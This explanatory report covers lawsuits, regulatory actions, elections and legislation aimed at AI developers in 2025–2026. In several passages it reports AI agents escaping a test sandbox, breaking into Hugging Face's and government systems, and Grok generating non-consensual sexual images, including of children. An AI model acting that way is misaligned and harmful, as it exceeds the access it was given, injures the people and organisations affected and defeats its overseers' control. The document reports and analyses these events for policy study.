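On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026) called the lawsuits the most significant coordinated state action against an AI company.

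The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. In response, OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

The financial claims could put considerable pressure on OpenAI because states can often collect a penalty for each violation. As in the authors' case, modest sums can add up to a serious threat. In a hypothetical case with 50,000 violations and a $10,000 penalty for each, OpenAI would owe $500 million. OpenAI must also defend itself in eight courts, and it might prefer changing ChatGPT nationally to maintaining a different version for each state that wins.

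The demand about self-improving models is much harder to turn into an enforceable order. Researchers have no agreed test of whether a model is aligned with human values, and people disagree about which values those should be. OpenAI's lawyers can also question how this demand relates to misleading statements to teenagers. The states' strongest evidence concerns how ChatGPT treats its users, so it supports changes to the chatbot more strongly than limits on research.

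### The lawsuit to halt development

On 12 November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They are Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; The Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. The groups want an immediate injunction barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best current model. They also want to stop AI systems from directing AI research autonomously, according to Nagle in *Just the Docs*.

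The non-profits base their case on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices and lets plaintiffs sue over breaches of other laws. They argue that the developers are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of many people. As evidence of harm, they cite a false police report and intrusions by AI agents into private companies and government databases.

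The non-profits rely on a California law that prevents a developer from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They still have to prove that the developers' conduct is unlawful.

The four groups also have to show that they can sue, because the Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from advanced AI, according to Boston 25 News. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a medical association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The court required the spending to serve the group's existing mission and to be separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

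Heat Initiative could plausibly argue that rogue AI agents distracted it from other work on children's safety. The argument is weaker for The Alliance for Secure AI, because campaigning about dangerous AI is its normal work. The case can probably continue if just one of the groups has standing.

A federal court would probably have been less receptive. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer living in Hawaii, sued to stop OpenAI from offering its products there until it adopted comprehensive safety measures. The judge in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2025) dismissed the case because the feared harms were speculative and would not affect Hunt differently from other residents. She also doubted that stopping OpenAI would help while similar companies continued to operate. Her order quotes another judge, who told plaintiffs worried about AI's risks to humanity that they were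 in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". She allowed Hunt to amend his complaint, which he did, but OpenAI raised the same objections again.

The non-profits avoid part of this problem by suing five developers at once. An injunction still wouldn't bind developers they didn't sue, including those in China.

The companies have several other likely defences. In Hunt's case, OpenAI argued that nuisance law doesn't cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends to products. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint, and they later settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's highest court took a narrower view in 2021 when it overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. In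 both cases the products had already injured people, whereas the non-profits mainly want to prevent harm from models that don't exist yet.

The developers can also argue that the decision belongs to legislators. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes large developers publish and follow safety frameworks, but doesn't require them to get permission to train a model. The developers will probably say that the legislature considered the danger and chose transparency over a ban. The non-profits can reply that a legislature does not authorise dangerous conduct just by declining to ban it. California courts have generally let unfair competition claims proceed unless another law clearly permits the conduct or bars the claim.

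Finally, the proposed order is vague. A judge would have to decide, for example, whether a new model counts as more capable if it is better than the current one at mathematics but worse at breaking into computers. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, acknowledges that a pause would need a clear definition of the forbidden work, government inspections and the power to stop violations, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*. A judge could appoint an expert to monitor the companies, but courts have no inspectors of their own.

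### Past harm and future risk

Courts are better equipped to deal with harm that has already happened than with harm that might. In the authors' case, the judge could identify the books, and the law set a range of damages for each one. To halt AI development, a judge would have to predict what future models will do and decide whether their danger outweighs their benefits to people who aren't in court. If the prediction was wrong, the order could cost the companies billions of dollars and delay useful products. Judges therefore have good reason to demand stronger evidence for restraining a whole industry than for compensating one victim.

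But compensation works badly for very large disasters, and not at all for one that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue. If a developer worth $2 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm to society is $100 billion. The company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $20 billion, and the threat of damages gives them too little reason to be careful. The non-profits make a related point by citing Anthropic's warning about uninsurable damages.

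A narrower request would be more likely to succeed. Hugging Face could easily show a concrete injury from OpenAI's agents and ask a judge to make OpenAI isolate its tests from the internet or submit to outside inspection. The judge could base that order on a documented intrusion and check whether OpenAI had obeyed it. The order wouldn't satisfy people who think the next generation of models is too dangerous to build, but it would restrain some of the conduct they fear, and the court wouldn't have to decide whether they are right.

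## What can regulators compel, and how do outsiders set them in motion?

Someone who can't afford to sue a developer can complain to a regulator for free. The regulator may be able to demand internal documents, fine the company or take a product off the market. But the regulator, not the complainant, decides whether to act, what to ask for and when to settle.

### From complaint to order

A regulator that learns of a problem first checks whether a law it enforces covers the problem. It then demands information from the company and chooses a remedy. Depending on its powers, it can negotiate promises, issue an order itself or ask a court for one.

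California sued OpenAI four months after the company's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, around the end of that month. He filed the lawsuit on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). A judge still has to decide whether OpenAI must change anything.

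Anyone could send Bonta information through his office's website, but he did not have to use it. Officials in one state can also prompt those in another. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to Sam Altman about the intrusion. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) had no legal force, but Alabama copied six of the 16 requests in its subpoena almost word for word from the letter, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

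Subpoenas can reach far into a company. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI for the name of everyone who raised a safety concern, and the subpoena covers board members and affiliates as well as staff. Those people would be useful witnesses, but an engineer who expects a state to collect her name may not put her next concern in writing, and the 15 attorneys general had asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers. States can also act together. In June, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about subjects including advertising, minors and sycophancy, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026).

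A company can still answer a subpoena with very little information. California's complaint says OpenAI supplied "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Attorney General Bonta's office. It also said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major developer has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

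Bonta wants an injunction, any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control were one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000 for 80 of them. If OpenAI's statements about safety had misled a million Californians and each person counted as a separate violation, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

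The state's own AI law was little help to Bonta. It requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but only if the incidents injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. Bonta therefore relied on older, broader laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. These let him act without waiting for new legislation, but he has to persuade a judge that they cover escaped AI agents.

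### OpenAI's restructuring

Attorneys general had much more leverage when OpenAI wanted something from them. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later set up a commercial subsidiary under the non-profit's control. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would partly own but no longer control. OpenAI said it needed a new structure to raise more money.

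The attorneys general of Delaware and California could both enforce the charitable purpose of OpenAI's non-profit, which is incorporated in Delaware and operates and holds assets in California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was acting for people everywhere, not just in her state.

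In April 2025, more than 50 non-profits, foundations and labour groups petitioned Bonta to investigate OpenAI and halt the conversion. They argued that OpenAI was handing the benefits of AI to "a handful of corporate investors and high-level employees", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025). Former OpenAI employees also urged the two attorneys general to stop the conversion. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable mission. The company denied that it was selling the non-profit and said it was strengthening it.

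The petition gave the attorneys general public support for taking a hard line, but it can't have started their investigations. Jennings had begun her review in October 2024, after news reports about the plan, and by January 2025 Bonta had asked how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

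In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its non-profit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. A regulator has an interest in saying so, but the evidence is good, because OpenAI abandoned the central part of its published plan while both officials were reviewing it and could have challenged it in court. Elon Musk was also suing to stop the restructuring, though Bonta had declined to join the lawsuit.

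A funding deadline strengthened the regulators' position. The Japanese investor SoftBank could reduce its contribution to a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025. A long lawsuit could therefore have cost OpenAI billions of dollars even if it eventually won. OpenAI could still raise the money if it left the non-profit in charge.

The attorneys general withdrew their objections that October in return for the commitments in the table. Most of the commitments come from the agreement signed by the California Department of Justice (2025), and Delaware's terms are similar.

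| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The non-profit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | This lasts only while the non-profit keeps a special class of shares, which its board may give up |
| Safety and profit | Directors must consider only the mission, not investors' interests, on safety and security | The directors decide what the mission requires |
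| Releases | The non-profit's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it | No outsider can require the committee to act |
| Separate boards | Within a year, the committee's chair and at least one other non-profit director must not sit on the company's board | The other directors can sit on both |
| Oversight | California gets regular meetings, and 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to a change of control or mission | California has no automatic veto and would have to go to court |

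The coalition had wanted Bonta to stop the conversion, but he didn't. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because nothing showed it had ever imposed its values on the business. The safety committee's power to halt a release is still a substantial gain on paper. It applies to unreleased models, which few outsiders can influence, and OpenAI can't materially change it without first telling the attorneys general.

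Enforcement has been much less visible. In May 2026 the coalition, now called EyesOnOpenAI, asked Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence from Musk's trial. It wanted an independent valuation of the non-profit's assets and a review of whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments (Economic Security Project, 2026, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*). Delaware has since subpoenaed OpenAI (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

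California's November lawsuit names the non-profit as a defendant, but neither of its two claims is for breach of the 2025 agreement. In that agreement, OpenAI promised Bonta "timely information" about its operations and quarterly access to senior managers. A year later, he accused the company of not answering his questions. Such a promise of information is hard to enforce if it doesn't specify what the company must provide.

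### Grok's sexualised images

xAI changed its Grok chatbot within days of the first government action against it. Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X, which xAI owned, were asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok often complied, and some of the pictures showed children.

| Date in January 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 9th | xAI | Restricted Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
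| 10th–11th | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok |
| 12th | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue |
| 14th | California | Announced an investigation |
| 14th | xAI | Said Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers |
| 16th | California | Sent a letter demanding that xAI stop producing the images |
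| 26th | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms |

The first change did little for the people in the pictures, and the British government complained that it merely turned the feature into a premium service. The second change went much further and came after two countries had blocked Grok and a third had opened an investigation. Public anger was also growing, so it is impossible to say how much each government contributed. But xAI probably extended the restriction to paying customers because it feared further blocks and fines.

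Indonesia and Malaysia could act quickly because they controlled access to Grok within their borders and didn't have to complete an investigation first. They restored access within about a month, after xAI promised safeguards. Blocking a chatbot also affects people who use it harmlessly, and a government could use the same power to suppress criticism.

xAI could also give way without damaging its main business. It had to restrict one feature that had little to do with making Grok more capable. Even so, it didn't fully solve the problem. Reuters journalists who tested Grok in early February still obtained sexualised pictures of people who they had said did not consent.

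A more general rule followed the episode. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban applies to every developer operating in the EU.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers over the models themselves. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and require corrections. In extreme cases, the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) explains.

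The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For a company growing very fast, last year's turnover can be a small fraction of this year's. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so a fine in 2026 couldn't exceed about $138 million, whereas 3% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be almost $1 billion.

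An order to withdraw a model could cost more than either. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

Members of the public can report suspected breaches through an official complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the obligations on general-purpose models. A parent could use it to complain about certain AI products, but not to allege that OpenAI had failed to assess a model's capacity for cyberattacks. Companies that build products on a developer's model can make that complaint, and insiders can report anonymously through a separate channel. Everyone else needs help from someone who can raise the issue, such as one of these companies or an expert on the Commission's scientific panel, which can alert the AI Office to dangerous models.

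The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after it gained the power to do so. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another for companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Accounts differ on whether the total of more than 30 recipients is for the second set or for both sets combined. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The Commission can fine a company just for giving a false or incomplete reply.

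On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and it had imposed no penalty. That was only six weeks after the requests, and a request doesn't imply that the recipient broke the law. But campaigners had wanted faster results. Before enforcement began, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

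The Commission's authority over unreleased models may also be limited. The Act mainly regulates models that developers put on the EU market, and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was still unreleased. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle. A developer could reply that a test in San Francisco is outside EU jurisdiction if the model never reaches a European customer. That argument would be harder to make about a model the developer later sold in Europe.

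### Questions without a penalty

Some official inquiries carry no immediate penalty. In September 2026 an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can compel companies to answer its questions, but it generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It usually has to obtain an order, then seek penalties if the company violates that order.

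Its questions can still influence companies before then. They were among the pressures on Character.AI before it ended open-ended chats for under-18s. Answering them is also expensive, and a company can't be sure which of the documents it hands over will later support a lawsuit.

An Australian parliamentary hearing in October 2026 had less power. It concerned an OpenAI agent's access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australian parliamentary committees can question witnesses and publish their evidence, but they can't fine a company for what its agent did or order it to test its models differently. A hearing mainly puts an account on the public record, where officials with stronger powers can find it. IBTimes UK reports that California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites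 in June. The hearing may not have been the source of that allegation, but a San Francisco court can impose consequences that the hearing couldn't.

### Are regulators captured or outpaced?

Regulators may come to serve the companies they supervise, a problem economists call regulatory capture. California has a reason to go easy on OpenAI. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The 2025 agreement also records OpenAI's promises to keep its headquarters in California and hire more people there. The state's economic interests may have made Bonta more willing to approve the restructuring, but they didn't stop him from suing OpenAI 13 months later.

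Political pressure from outside may be a bigger problem in Europe. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The Commission still went ahead with its AI requests, and etailment reports that in September Google changed how it displayed search results. But sending a request is easier than making an American company withdraw its best model, so the AI Act hasn't yet had a comparable test.

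The other objection, that AI changes too quickly for regulators to keep up, is largely right about testing. The Commission is still building secure facilities to examine the most advanced models itself, and until they are ready it will depend heavily on what developers and outside evaluators tell it. It does have a panel of 60 experts, and US states can hire specialists. Delaware hired an investment bank when it reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. California can also charge the non-profit for experts, but only to review major corporate changes, not to test a model.

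But delay can also help regulators. When OpenAI needed approval to restructure, Delaware could take more than a year because the delay was a problem for OpenAI. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI can keep developing models while it argues with California, so delay helps the company unless a judge intervenes early. Regulators would therefore have more influence over dangerous models if developers needed permission before training or releasing them. The drawback is that a cautious or understaffed agency could also delay safe and useful models.

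A regulator also needs control over something the developer is unwilling to lose, such as access to a market. OpenAI and Anthropic have customers in the EU and would put that business at risk by ignoring an order, unlike Clearview, which avoided paying most of its European fines. They could respond by releasing their newest models elsewhere first. A small country acting alone has less leverage, but a company can find it harder to dismiss several countries that act within days of one another, as they did over Grok.

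## How does public opinion reach developers through elections and legislation?

Regulators can use only the powers that legislators give them, and voters choose the legislators. The public can therefore influence developers through elections, but only if several things happen. People must care enough about AI to vote on it, candidates must take up their concerns, and a legislature must pass a bill that makes developers do something they wouldn't have done anyway. Most American voters are worried about AI, yet by early December 2026 only a few states, and not Congress, had passed laws on how developers test or release their most capable models.

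### What voters think, and how much they care

NBC News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. According to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the opposite.

Someone who worries about AI may still not want it regulated, because they may trust the government even less. Gallup measured support for regulation more directly in spring 2025, when it asked about 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. 80% chose the rules and 9% chose faster development. Because choosing the rules meant accepting that development might slow, the result is more informative than asking whether rules are a good idea. But Gallup didn't ask about any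 particular bill.

Voters give AI a lower priority than many other issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI "very important" to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, and AI ranked 11th of 16 issues. It was very important to 54% of those who supported Democratic candidates and 34% of those who supported Republicans.

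Voters who do care about AI also need to see a difference between the parties. In NBC's March poll, 20% said Republicans would handle AI better and 19% said Democrats, while 33% thought neither party was doing a good job and 24% thought they were about the same. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, by contrast, reports that 51% of 1,001 registered voters preferred the Democrats in April and 46% the Republicans. Almost nobody was undecided, so Fox's pollsters probably pressed people to choose a party. NBC's poll suggests that many of them had no real preference.

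AI looked more important in the November exit polls. Two-thirds of voters told NBC's pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. In the same poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the question covered both AI and data centres. The combined 56% therefore probably includes many people who were thinking about their electricity bills rather than the safety of AI models.

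CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. This may not be independent confirmation, because NBC conducted its exit poll jointly with other news organisations.

About nine in ten voters called the cost of living a "major" issue, and about as many said the same of government corruption, in a poll that let them choose as many issues as they liked. When asked for the single most important problem facing the country, 39% chose the economy and 33% chose the state of democracy, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump*. AI wasn't among the six options, so the poll doesn't measure how many people voted mainly because of it.

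Candidates had noticed the change in public opinion. According to a *Washington Post* analysis described in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), candidates' online posts about data centres went from mostly positive to significantly negative between 2024 and 2026. The shift occurred in both parties. Data centres are easier to campaign on than safety tests for unreleased models, because voters can see the buildings and blame them for higher bills.

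### AI money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs spent heavily on AI policy in the midterms. One of them, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife helped fund it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

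Public First wants stricter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go towards elections. Even with that condition, such a gift may free other donors' money for campaigns.

People who lead or invest in frontier developers therefore funded both sides. Critics suspect that Anthropic supports regulation to burden its rivals, though the same rules would apply to Anthropic. The donors' money narrowed the debate because both networks promote AI, and voters who wanted to stop the development of more powerful models had no comparably rich group to represent them.

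| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress supported | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

NDTV Profit published these figures when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Public First supplied its own spending total. A tracker run by the writer Molly White shows only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, so the two totals probably include other spending, such as support for candidates for state office.

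### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future appears to have been more successful, but it mostly supported candidates who were likely to win anyway. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It should expect 42 winners even if its money makes no difference. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

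Counting candidates also doesn't show how much a group spent on each. In *Election results*, White examined primaries for 88 seats in which crypto and AI super PACs had spent money. The groups achieved their aim in 80 of them (91%), but 28% of the money went to the losing side.

The general election was also a poor test because voters turned against Republicans across the country. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, so a group's win rate depended partly on how many Republicans it had backed in competitive seats.

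The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an obvious ally for Leading the Future.

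The attack on Bores may also have been meant to warn legislators elsewhere that writing an AI law could end their careers. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written AI laws in California and Colorado, still won House seats with Public First's help. The attack also mobilised supporters of AI safety and contributed to the staff discontent that led Brockman to cancel a further donation.

The industry spent more in South Carolina than on any other close race in the general election. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million according to Stan, or $4.1 million according to NDTV Profit, to help the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. The industry's support may have hurt Graham, but Republicans also lost major races in Texas and Ohio, so it is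 unclear whether she would have won without it.

Even candidates who win don't necessarily do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, another major beneficiary, called for "federal guardrails". But a group that opposes regulation can succeed without every winner's agreement, because a bill must pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and its opponents can defeat it at any of these stages. A few sympathetic legislators in key positions may be enough to weaken it.

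### What happened to California's first bill

One example is Senate Bill 1047, which Wiener introduced in California in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and pay for an annual outside audit.

In July of that year, Anthropic wrote to legislators asking for changes to the bill. In August, Wiener amended it and said he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry.

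| Subject | Before the August amendments | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties before any harm | The attorney general could seek them for unsafe practices alone | Only if there was an imminent threat to public safety |
| Developers' duty | "Reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it |
| Supervision | A new Frontier Model Division in the state government | No separate division |
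| False statements to the state | Could count as perjury, a crime | Civil penalties only |

This is strong evidence of influence, because Anthropic had put its requests in writing and the sponsor publicly connected the changes to them. Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" did not make the public less safe, since reasonable care is a familiar legal standard and nobody knew how a court would interpret the original wording. But dropping the penalties for unsafe practices removed much of the attorney general's power to act before a disaster.

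After the amendments weakened the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did some academics and members of Congress. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

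### The state laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. Wiener introduced a narrower bill, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Unlike the vetoed bill, the act contains no general duty of reasonable care and doesn't require an outside audit.

The leading developers had already published the safety frameworks that the act requires, so it changed their conduct less than one might expect from its duties. Its main effect is probably to make those frameworks harder to abandon.

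New York's RAISE Act lost some of its strongest provisions too. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to drop the prohibition and reduce the maximum fine to $3 million. Anthropic took in about $3 million every 35 minutes during the first nine months of 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027.

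Illinois has since required independent audits, an important part of the vetoed Californian bill. Under a law that only requires transparency, the public learns mostly what a developer chooses to report. An auditor can check whether the developer carried out the tests it promised, although how useful the audit is depends heavily on who chooses the auditor and what information the developer must provide.

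The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which only 131 became law. Industry opposition doesn't always stop a bill. In 2026 the CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The fight over preemption

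Developers that lose in the states can ask the federal government to override state laws, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but failed.

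President Trump then tried to get some of the same results without Congress. A president can't repeal state laws, but in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Even so, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI.

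Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a weaker law in May 2026, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had challenged the act but before any court had ruled. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but they weren't the only reason. Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it.

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The original text would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI.

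On 19 November, after the Democrats' victory, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them three, the original clause would probably block the state's rule. Under floor preemption, the state could enforce its rule because it is stricter.

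Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that companies need consistent rules across all 50 states and that conflicting ones are especially expensive for small businesses. This is a reasonable concern about laws on ordinary AI products, but a weaker argument against state safety laws for frontier models, because only a few very large companies have to follow them. Those companies could comply with the strictest state's rules everywhere.

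Supporters of state laws point out that Congress has been slow to act. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to a provision that would override state laws for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", he said at a debate (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The National Governors Association has proposed a compromise in which the federal government handles national and international risks, and states govern how people use AI in areas they already oversee (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

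### What the new Congress can do

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and plan many AI bills. These would include independent testing of advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI, according to McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026).

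Passing these bills will be hard. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republican votes. Trump, who has preferred a voluntary agreement with developers, could still veto the result. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. Sanders thinks Trump might be persuaded because "he changes his mind every day".

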